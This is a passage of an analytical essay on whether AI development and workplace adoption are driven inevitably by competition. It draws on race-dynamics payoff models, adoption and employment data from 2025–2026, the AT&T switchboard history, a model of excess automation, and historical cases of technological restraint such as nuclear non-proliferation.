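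Before collecting the data, the two researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 players, the opponent's last move did predict unsafe choices. In the fullest versions of that analysis, the odds of playing unsafe were nearly twice as high after the opponent had done so.

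Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. The main effect of a player's position was statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The researchers also chose these analyses after their original predictions had failed, so the results need replication before anyone relies on them. If the finding about opponents holds up, it is mildly encouraging, because people who copy a reckless rival may also copy a careful one.

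### Money and promises in 2026

Companies are acting as if they were in a race, and they are borrowing to help pay for the nearly $1 trillion a year going into AI infrastructure. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year.

Debt makes it harder for a company to stop. It owes the interest on a data centre whether or not it trains a larger model there, so it may as well train one. But debt also makes the company depend on lenders. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expect. If those profits don't come, lenders can refuse to lend more, however much the companies fear one another. Rivalry explains why each company matches the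 others' spending, but it doesn't guarantee that investors will keep thinking the spending is worthwhile.

More rivals don't always mean more investment. Fernández Domingos and Han cite economic research in which competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it. A company that expects others to copy its work within months has less to gain from paying for it. Chinese developers already follow the American leaders closely, which could in time weaken the motive to lead, but there is little sign of that in spending so far.

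States can support AI companies when private investors hesitate. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which governments, afraid of foreign rivals and desperate for growth, pass special laws that favour AI companies. The companies use that advantage to buy up other industries and become powerful enough to resist later restrictions. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, but a mild version would be enough to keep AI companies funded after private lenders pulled back.

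The clearest case of competitive pressure may be Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, which applied whatever its competitors did. The decision was among the complaints in a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Anthropic has emphasized safety more than most of its rivals, so it was probably the leading developer most likely to promise to stop alone.

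That is fairly strong evidence against relying on one company's restraint. It is weak evidence about a joint pause, because a side that waits alone gets 0 in both payoff tables. A company would drop such a promise in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in a trust dilemma if it expected its rivals to carry on. Dario Amodei's later call for a slowdown doesn't show which dilemma the companies face. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers both waiting to both racing, so it has an incentive to call for a general slowdown and then keep racing.

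### Does believing in the race create it?

Fisher and Severini object that the race to build AGI is partly a product of the belief that AGI is coming. They trace the argument from competition to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In 1993 Vinge included the human desire for an advantage among his reasons for expecting machines to surpass us. He argued that people would stop at nothing to be first because so much would be at stake. Fisher and Severini reply that this pressure acts on people who already believe AGI is coming. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to think it was.

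They argue for this but don't test it, though the payoff tables show when it could be right. Beliefs about the other side decide the outcome in the trust dilemma, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is worth 1 more whatever the other side does. In the trust dilemma, if each side thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will wait, waiting is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so both wait. If speeches about an unstoppable race lower that estimate to 40%, waiting is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so both race. Each side then takes the other's racing as proof that the speeches were right.

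Confidence in the research claim, that the technology will work, can similarly help make the investment claim true. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states that are sure superintelligence is possible are more inclined to race, while doubt about whether anyone can win makes a pause more attractive.

Some people also have reasons to encourage the belief. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use the language of an arms race to persuade lawmakers to give up regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".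 According to the article, some people who describe AI as a race with China believe it, while others want contracts or looser rules.

The number of people who describe AI as a race is therefore poor evidence that it is one. The story may still be true, since a company can profit from saying that China is racing when China is in fact racing.

Few experiments have tested whether such messages change minds. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 survey experiment that gave Americans different messages about an arms race with China. Most messages hardly changed what people wanted. Among people given one of them, however, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27%, so opinions can shift, though apparently not easily.

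*Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, a University of Vienna paper, describes experiments in the United States and Britain. People who were told that AI replaces jobs reported significantly less trust in democratic institutions. The researchers suggest that telling people AI's future is not set in stone could counteract this. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments varied what people were told about jobs, not whether they were told AI's future is inevitable.

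American polls suggest that the public thinks leading in AI matters but does not accept that the race justifies looser rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's view of AI as a contest for dominance. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. But in an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned that risk.

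Talk of inevitability hasn't made people like AI. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports a growing backlash and cites a Gallup survey in which only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI.

Fisher and Severini's objection, however, is about competitors' beliefs, and these surveys sampled the public. Voters can influence what a government does, but executives, investors and officials decide whether to pay for the next data centre. Nobody appears to have tried the direct test, which would be to tell some of these decision-makers that their rivals were likely to wait and others that they weren't, then compare how much each group was prepared to spend.

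## Once AI works, must employers adopt it, and must it replace workers?

Millions of employers decide whether to use AI, far more than the few companies and governments that decide whether to pay for the next data centre to develop it. The adoption claim combines two predictions about these employers, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that they will adopt AI quickly, because those that don't will lose business to those that do. The second is that they will use it to replace workers rather than to help them.

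### What an employer saves

Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year, an AI system that can do some of the same work costs $10,000 a year, and fitting the system into the business costs $100,000 once. If the AI does a share *f* of the work and the employer can cut its wage bill in proportion, then:

*Payback time = 100,000 / (60,000f − 10,000) years*

| Share of the work AI does | Net saving per year | Payback time |
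|---|---|---|
| 30% | $8,000 | 12.5 years |
| 50% | $20,000 | 5 years |
| 70% | $32,000 | 3.1 years |
| 100% | $50,000 | 2 years |

Below about 17%, the employer never recovers the money. These figures are invented, but they show why the cost of integration can matter more than the price of the AI. If the AI were free, the payback time at 70% would fall only from 3.1 years to 2.4. If one $100,000 project covered ten workers instead of one, the payback time would fall to less than four months. So large employers have more reason to adopt early.

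An employer that expects AI to improve quickly may also do better by waiting. If integration costs $100,000 now but will cost $60,000 next year, an employer that waits spends $40,000 less on integration and gives up only the $32,000 that AI would have saved it during the year.

The calculation changes if a rival has already adopted AI. Suppose that wages are a firm's only cost and that it breaks even by charging customers $60,000 for each worker's output. Its rival uses AI for 70% of the work, spends $28,000 to produce the same output and cuts its price to $45,000. If the firm matches that price without adopting AI, it loses $15,000 a year for each worker. If it adopts AI, it makes $17,000 a year and needs almost six years to recover the $100,000.

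Adopting AI would still leave the firm $32,000 a year better off than not adopting it. But without AI the firm now loses money, and it has less income to pay for the change. If the rival cut its price to $28,000, the firm could never recover the $100,000 and would do better to close. Competition can therefore spread AI in two ways, by making firms adopt it or by replacing them with firms that have. Both depend on the rival being able to take on many more customers and choosing to lower its prices.

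### Ninety years to replace the operator

Even a rich and well-informed employer can be slow to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, replaced the operators who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and AT&T finished the conversion in 1978.

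AT&T had good reasons to automate telephone switching quickly. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half its workforce. The number of possible connections between subscribers grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. In 1917 the company's engineers expected machines to cut the number of operators it needed by 70–80%.

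For the first thirty years the switches weren't good enough. AT&T tested some in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved much money nor improved the service. The rest of the business also depended on the operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped people who didn't know a number. To replace them, AT&T needed new handsets, directories and accounting methods, as well as equipment to link manual exchanges to automatic ones. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so the company added letters to the numbers on the dial. It also had to teach the public to use the dial.

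Most of the remaining delay came from small exchanges. Mechanical switching paid off in big cities, where manual switching had become too complicated. A few operators could manage in a small town, so AT&T waited until the machines improved or the town grew. Feigenbaum and Gross think the Depression and the Second World War were too short to explain much of the lag.

The main doubt about applying this case to AI is that AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross answer that regulation, if anything, encouraged AT&T to buy machines, because it could use capital spending to justify higher rates. But its subscribers could not leave for a competitor that had automated first, so we can't tell from this case how fast AT&T would have automated under that threat. The case does show that an employer may automate without a rival forcing it to. AT&T did so because manual service was becoming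 more expensive as the network grew.

Some technologies spread much faster. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers could plant without changing much else about their work, and antibiotics, which doctors could prescribe like other medicines. How quickly AI spreads may depend on whether employers can add it to existing jobs or have to reorganize the business around it.

### The case for slow diffusion

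The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Tawil 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*). A central part of their case is that AI's reliability improves more slowly than its ability. They found that OpenAI's models from the end of 2025 were not much more reliable than those from a year and a half earlier. Developers took more than two decades to make self-driving cars reliable, although prototypes could drive long before that.

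Tawil points out that even if a model is right 99% of the time, a person may have to check all its work, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. In the payback example, suppose AI drafts everything but a worker still spends 30% of the old hours checking it. The AI saves 70% of the labour, and the payback time rises from two years to 3.1.

People who share this view also argue that the models still can't do many complex jobs, but that argument has become much less convincing. In March 2026 the best AI system that Scale AI tested could complete only about 4% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, and models have improved a great deal since. Even in March, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as equal to or better than a professional's on 83% of a set of office tasks written by experienced professionals for an OpenAI test. Those tasks took people seven hours on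 average, but each came with a clear brief, and many jobs include working out what needs doing.

One reply to the argument about reorganisation is that some professions have a very large incentive to adopt AI. Leading lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, so a firm could afford to spend a lot on integration to save some of their time. Another reply is that AI reaches most office workers through computers and internet connections they already have, whereas AT&T had to rewire its exchanges. AI agents can also write some of the software that connects them to an employer's systems, which lowers the cost of integration.

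Dario Amodei replies that start-ups will take customers from firms that are slow to adopt AI. This is plausible for software or marketing, where customers can switch suppliers easily, but much less plausible for hospitals and courts. Licensing rules also protect some professionals from new competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about much of the economy even if a few industries change within several years.

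### How much employers use it

Many employers have adopted AI, but most use it lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms were using AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

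The adoption rate is much lower in an official American survey. The investment bank Goldman Sachs used Census Bureau data to estimate that 25% of US business establishments had adopted AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so the figure isn't directly comparable with earlier ones. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026) reports that adoption is above 60% in information technology and publishing.

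Small businesses probably explain part of the difference between the surveys. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports a comparison by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The gap in AI adoption between firms with at least 250 employees and firms with fewer than 50 widened from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. The payback example would lead us to expect this, since a large firm can spread the cost of integration over more workers.

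The same OECD report drew on a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. In most of the OECD and G20 countries, between 60% and 75% of adults use generative AI (which produces text, images or code) at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it for work every day. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports a European Central Bank survey in which around 18% of workers used AI daily at work and 44% used it weekly. The gap between the two daily figures is smaller than it looks, because the European survey counted only people with jobs, while the OECD's figure is a share of all adults. If 60% of adults have jobs, 18% of workers is about 11% of adults.

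In the European survey, 56% of those who used AI at work said it helped them complete more work. Those who saw no increase most often cited the time spent checking and correcting the results, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reliability. The OECD estimates that adoption so far could raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, but says firms will realise this potential gain only as they reorganise.

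### What has happened to jobs so far

Large surveys of employers have found little effect on total employment. *The employment impact of AI* (OECD, December 2026) surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers and found no widespread displacement. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of the surveyed employers that used AI had cut staff in the past year, and 39% had added staff. Among those that didn't use AI, 12% had cut staff.

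Among the AI users that cut staff, only 9% said AI had played an important part, and another 24% called it a minor factor. That 9% is about 1% of all employers using AI. The 39% is not evidence that AI creates jobs, because companies that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI.

A survey by the employment law firm Littler, which Hürriyet Daily News also reports, is more worrying. Of nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers in Europe, 28% reported workforce cuts linked to AI, up from 13% in 2025, and another 32% reported reduced hiring. But the question covered AI that employers expected to use as well as AI they were already using. A company that cuts staff because it believes AI will soon do their jobs may have to rehire if that doesn't happen.

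Payroll records can show changes that a survey of whole firms misses. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare workers in occupations heavily exposed to AI with workers in other occupations, controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations fell 16% relative to the others, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work, and it remained when they excluded technology companies.

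The three economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026. The revision used data up to June and put the gap for young workers at 19%, up from 15% in July 2025, according to Exame's *Mercado de trabalho sente efeito da IA primeiro entre jovens* (2026). The gap would be 19% if, for example, employment of young people fell from 100 to 89 in exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 110 elsewhere, so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Most of the gap seems to come from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. The economists caution that the data don't prove AI was the cause.

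Goldman Sachs economists found a much weaker relationship across whole occupations in the United States, Canada and France. According to Infobae's description of their September 2026 analysis, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with only 0.1 percentage points less employment growth a year. If the effect is proportional, employment in an occupation with 50% exposure would grow about 1.5 percentage points less over three years than in one with no exposure.

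That result may be compatible with the 19% shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25. If they hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, the shortfall reduces its total employment by only 1.9%. In the OECD's survey, too, 47% of employers who said AI had played some role in their staff cuts reported that the cuts had hit people early in their careers harder, and 9% reported the opposite.

Call centres are one of the few industries where total employment is clearly falling. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT launched it stalled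 or declined while other office work kept growing.

Timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots were responsible, though the comparison with other office work makes a general slowdown an unlikely explanation. In the United States, Goldman Sachs found call-centre employment 39% below its trend. That figure is larger partly because it is measured from the trend rather than from peak employment. It could also include jobs that moved abroad. A Fortune article on why AI had not displaced call-centre workers in India and the Philippines quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries by reducing language barriers.

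### How to read a layoff count

Goldman Sachs has also counted 208,000 layoffs in the United States that employers announced and publicly attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count is too low in one respect, because it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that employers didn't refill, which seem to be the main way AI has affected young workers. It may also be too high, because some announced cuts may never happen, and a company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient.

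The monthly figures are erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted 38,579 attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, IBTimes UK reports. AI's ability to do people's jobs can't have collapsed between May and October and then recovered within a month, so the swings probably reflect when a few large companies announced cuts and what reasons they gave.

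Goldman Sachs also estimates that employment in construction linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this would be a mistake, because the layoffs figure is a count of announcements, while the construction figure is an estimate against a trend that starts in 2022. The construction jobs also depend on companies continuing to build, and they come from investment in AI rather than from employers using it.

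Goldman Sachs uses a model to include jobs that employers never created. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that AI reduces US payroll growth by about 25,000 jobs a month where it replaces people and adds about 9,000 where it helps them. The net reduction of 16,000 a month is more than three times the rate of announced layoffs, but still small for a country with well over 150 million jobs.

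### Forecasts

Most of the forecasts are larger than any effect measured so far, and they don't all cover the same outcome. The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to cut employment at their own firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects net job losses of less than 2–4% over five years. Goldman Sachs now forecasts that AI will displace about 9% of American workers over a decade, up from its earlier forecast of 6–7%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026).

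| Forecaster | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in four countries | 0.7% fewer jobs at their own firms | 3 years |
| Employees in the same study | 0.5% more jobs at their firms | 3 years |
| Acemoglu | Net job losses below 2–4% | 5 years |
| Goldman Sachs | 9% of US workers displaced | 10 years |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disrupted | 1–5 years |

A displaced worker may find another job, so Goldman's 9% is not a forecast of unemployment and could be consistent with Acemoglu's figure. Amodei's forecast concerns one group of jobs, where the payroll data already show a decline. But even a 19% shortfall among young people in exposed occupations is far smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs. Goldman Sachs also warns that a recession could speed up displacement, because firms short of customers look harder for ways to cut labour costs.

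The people who lose their jobs may fare much worse than the totals suggest. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the fact that American cities switched to dial telephones at different times to study the effect on young women, who held most of the operators' jobs. Automation eliminated most of those jobs, but Feigenbaum and Gross found that it did not reduce the overall employment of later generations, who went into clerical and service work instead. However, women already working as operators were more likely to have a lower-paid occupation or no job at all ten years later.

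Call-centre workers seem to be having a similar experience. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs moved into better-paid work such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

### Is a replacement always better than a tool?

So far, many employers have adopted AI but use it only in limited ways, and most of the harm has fallen on newcomers. The claim that AI must eventually do nearly all jobs needs a further argument. Barnett and colleagues base theirs on an example in which a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any human cleaners.

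The argument is strongest for the last part of a job. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person must do the other 10%, each person can produce at most ten times as much as before. Automating the last 10% removes that limit. An employer may therefore gain more from automating that last part than from all the earlier automation, which gives AI companies a reason to keep automating after they have built a good assistant.

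But removing the limit is worth paying for only if the robots are cheap and enough people want the extra rooms cleaned. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans one room an hour. A machine that doubles the cleaner's speed cuts the labor cost to $10 a room. If the machine itself adds less than $5 a room, the assisted cleaner is cheaper than a robot that costs $15 a room, but not one that costs $5. To match the $5 robot, the cleaner would have to clean four rooms an hour with a free machine or accept a lower wage. Barnett and his co-authors are in effect predicting that robots will keep getting cheaper until no tool can make up for the cost of a person. That may well happen, but the example of the thousand rooms doesn't show that it will.

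*Power and Progress* (2023), by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, argues that technology can develop in more than one direction and that powerful people choose which. In the book's account, workers have shared in the gains mainly when new machines created new tasks for them and when they had enough bargaining power to claim a share. According to IBTimes UK, Acemoglu likewise argues that job losses from AI are not inevitable and that too much investment goes into replacing workers instead of helping them.

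Automation can displace workers without raising productivity much, which economists call "so-so" automation. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one employee to watch over them. The shop saves some money, but the technology creates few new tasks for the other three cashiers.

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the payroll study, argued in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap" that researchers and companies focus too much on building machines that imitate people. Workers lose bargaining power to a machine's owner if the machine can do exactly what they do, but they keep some if it helps them do new things, which can also create more value. Brynjolfsson imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automated every job of the time. People would have had free pottery and tunics, but no vaccines or computers, because no existing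 job produced them.

This is a good argument against treating automation as the whole of progress, but it is a weaker answer to Barnett and his co-authors, who predict which technologies competition will favor, not which would be best for workers. A shop will install the checkouts if they save it money, even if another technology would have been better for everyone. And if AI becomes as capable as Barnett and his co-authors expect, it could also do the new jobs that Brynjolfsson hopes people will invent.

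### Could people steer AI as they steered energy?

Luke Drago accepts that competition matters and proposes to change which technology is competitive. His model is renewable energy. For a long time, solar power cost too much to compete with coal and oil. Governments and investors funded it anyway to avoid the damage from fossil fuels. As manufacturers produced more panels, they learned to make them more cheaply, and solar power eventually became competitive without that funding.

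Drago thinks AI that helps people could follow a similar learning curve, because workers who fear for their jobs will pay for tools that keep them employable, and there are far more workers than companies looking to automate. Individuals also buy software faster than large companies do, so developers could improve these tools more quickly. He suggests building each person an AI that is trained on that person's knowledge and acts only in their interest. He also suggests building powerful systems for narrow purposes, like the protein-modelling program AlphaFold. His company, Workshop Labs, is developing the personal AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, just as Barnett and his co-authors have one in full automation.

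The analogy with solar power is weak in two ways. Solar power only had to become cheaper, because its electricity does the same job as electricity from coal. A better AI tool can make each hour of a person's work more productive, but that person still needs a wage to cover food and rent, which don't get cheaper as the tool improves. A fully automated competitor doesn't have that cost. AI that assists workers also shares most of its technology with AI that replaces them. A company that improves a model to help an accountant has probably brought it closer to doing the accounts alone, whereas a better solar panel does nothing to improve a coal plant.

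Drago acknowledges some of this. He says he can't guarantee that his approach will work, and he worries that the opportunity won't last. Once employers have automated enough jobs, the people who held them will have less money to spend on tools, and the market he is relying on will shrink. Governments had decades to develop an alternative in response to climate change, but they may not have that long with AI.

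His argument is stronger for the near future. Like Barnett and his co-authors, he thinks tools that assist people are more useful today, and the payroll study found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks. This suggests that the kind of AI an employer uses affects its workers, although part of the explanation may be that some jobs are easier to automate. Even if full automation eventually prevails, the choice of tools could determine how many people have jobs in the meantime.

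### When firms automate too much

Competition can also lead firms to automate more than is in their own interest. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this mathematically, based on the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages, but most of the loss from that worker's reduced spending falls on other firms.

In the model, *N* identical firms each choose what share α of their workers to replace. Replacing a worker saves the firm *s* and reduces spending on the industry's products by *ℓ*. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate set by *k*. When the answers lie between 0 and 1, the two levels of automation are:

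*What each firm chooses: α = (s − ℓ/N) / k*

*What would be best for all the firms together: α = (s − ℓ) / k*

A single firm's calculation differs from the whole industry's only in that the firm counts one *N*th of the lost spending, where *N* is the number of firms. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. At a wage of $60,000, replacing a worker saves $42,000 and costs the industry $21,000 in sales. If there are seven firms, the one that replaces the worker loses only $3,000 of those sales.

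With *k* at $60,000, each of the seven firms replaces 65% of its workers, although they would all make more profit at 35%. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss. With a very large number of firms, the share rises to 70%, twice the most profitable level. Workers then earn less in wages, and owners less in profit, than they could have.

Firms that foresee the problem still automate to this level, because doing so is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. An agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason, unless somebody could enforce it. In the model, a tax on each automated task can remove the problem, but a basic income paid to everyone doesn't change how much firms automate.

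The result depends on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, *ℓ* is zero and firms automate as much as they should. If they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, because each one ignores the extra customers it creates for the others. Measured by the firms' joint profits, the excess also disappears when AI is so cheap and easy to install that replacing everyone would maximise those profits, though workers could still be much worse off.

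A more serious objection is that owners who earn more may spend the extra money elsewhere or save it, and lower interest rates would normally lead somebody else to invest those savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that this process stalls when interest rates are already near zero or when workers' losses are lasting. The first condition doesn't hold in the United States in 2026, where long-term rates have risen by about one percentage point since the start of the year. Their argument therefore depends mainly on workers' losses being lasting.

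The history of telephone operators suggests that income losses differ between generations. Women who entered the workforce after the switch to dial found other jobs, so they probably lost little income. Many of the existing operators never recovered the income they lost. If AI displaces people faster than AT&T did, more of them will be in the operators' position at once, and the losses in the model will be larger.

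## Have societies ever given up a technology that offered an advantage?

Researchers have found many apparent cases of restraint, in which a society could have developed or used a technology and chose not to, or chose to wait, though some are much more convincing than others. These cases bear on the investment and adoption claims because, if competition is as powerful as those claims assume, few societies should ever have turned down a technology that would have made them richer or stronger.

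### How researchers find the cases

Matthijs Maas has compiled a list of about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he says many of them need much more study. *Paths Untaken*, his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, gives some examples. The Soviet Union cancelled an early form of the internet. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

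Some of the cases show restraint only in a loose sense. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, not because they rejected it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. The sample also includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, the American AI programme of the 1980s that missed its own goals. The government may have stopped funding it because the research was failing rather than out of restraint.

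The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, and then picks promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated:

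- nuclear power
- geoengineering, which would cool the planet by, for example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere
- human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine

It also lists eleven plausible cases that the group hasn't investigated, including fracking, airships and genetically modified crops.

Both collections have the same fault as the 1922 list of 148 duplicate inventions. The researchers chose cases because restraint had apparently happened, so we can't use them to estimate how often it happens. That would require a list of all the technologies people were tempted to build, including those they did build.

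Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is. A weapon that nobody built leaves little or no record, while people remember the failures of arms control. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked. But people can also overestimate restraint, since some abandoned projects really were unworkable and some governments only pretend to stop. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives Soviet research on biological weapons as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people considered wrong.

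### A rule about substitutes and speed

According to the rule that Barnett and colleagues rely on, restraint fails when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage, but is easy when a good substitute exists. This rule would explain which of these attempts succeed.

The rule could mean that *somebody* will build such a technology or that *everybody* who can build it will. Barnett and his co-authors write that humanity seems unable to forgo the technology "entirely", which commits them only to the first meaning. The difference matters a great deal for nuclear weapons.

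The table applies the same questions to seven cases. Several of the entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Advantage | Substitute | Who could do it | Could outsiders see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Overwhelming, within years | An ally's protection | Two dozen states or more | Often, but not always | Most states refused, nine have them |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, over decades | Coal, gas, hydropower | Most rich countries | Yes | Refusal in some countries, delay in others |
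| Human cloning | Slow, over generations | Ordinary reproduction | Specialist laboratories | With difficulty | Refusal so far |
| Geoengineering | Very large but shared, over years | Cutting emissions | Large countries | Yes | Delay, even of research |
| Covid challenge trials | Very large but shared, within months | Slower ordinary trials | Drug companies | Yes | Delay |
| Strong encryption in the 1990s | Large, immediate | Weaker encryption | Anyone with a computer | Hardly | Restraint failed |
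| Guns in Japan, 1600s to 1853 | Large in war, small in peace | Swords and bows | Japanese gunsmiths | Partly, through registers | Limited use |

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

Nuclear weapons are the best historical evidence for the rule, and also that forecasts of inevitability can go wrong. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country physically able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. In March 1963, when four nations had them, President Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*).

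*The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an Asterisk article by Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, describes US intelligence on which countries might build nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy's defence secretary named eight that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads, which it dismantled in 1989. The other four countries never built any.

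Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen started one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. So about two thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never got it, including seven that had started a programme.

Robichaud thinks the forecasters went wrong by assuming that the barriers were technical. Most countries that could have built the bomb weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it, for four reasons that strengthened one another. The superpowers protected allies that gave up their nuclear ambitions. Exporters restricted the necessary equipment and materials. Countries that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes, such as those Israel carried out in Iraq and Syria. And as more governments joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, a norm developed against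 having nuclear weapons at all.

Inspection was the weak point in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the basic agreements, international inspectors visited only the sites that a country declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that they discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Robichaud thinks a careful, patient cheat would probably succeed. Restraint therefore depended on most governments not wanting to cheat.

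This record refutes the claim that everyone who can build an overwhelming weapon will, but not the claim that someone will. After the Second World War the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the plan had little chance. The Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko later wrote that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that Truman wouldn't either.

Barnett and his co-authors could also reply that Germany and Japan had a substitute for nuclear weapons, because the United States promised to defend them. That is fair, but the substitute existed only because an ally had the bomb. An ally's protection explains how most countries could go without nuclear weapons, but it gives no reason to think that all of them could have. South Africa fits this explanation less well, because it dismantled its warheads without having a nuclear ally.

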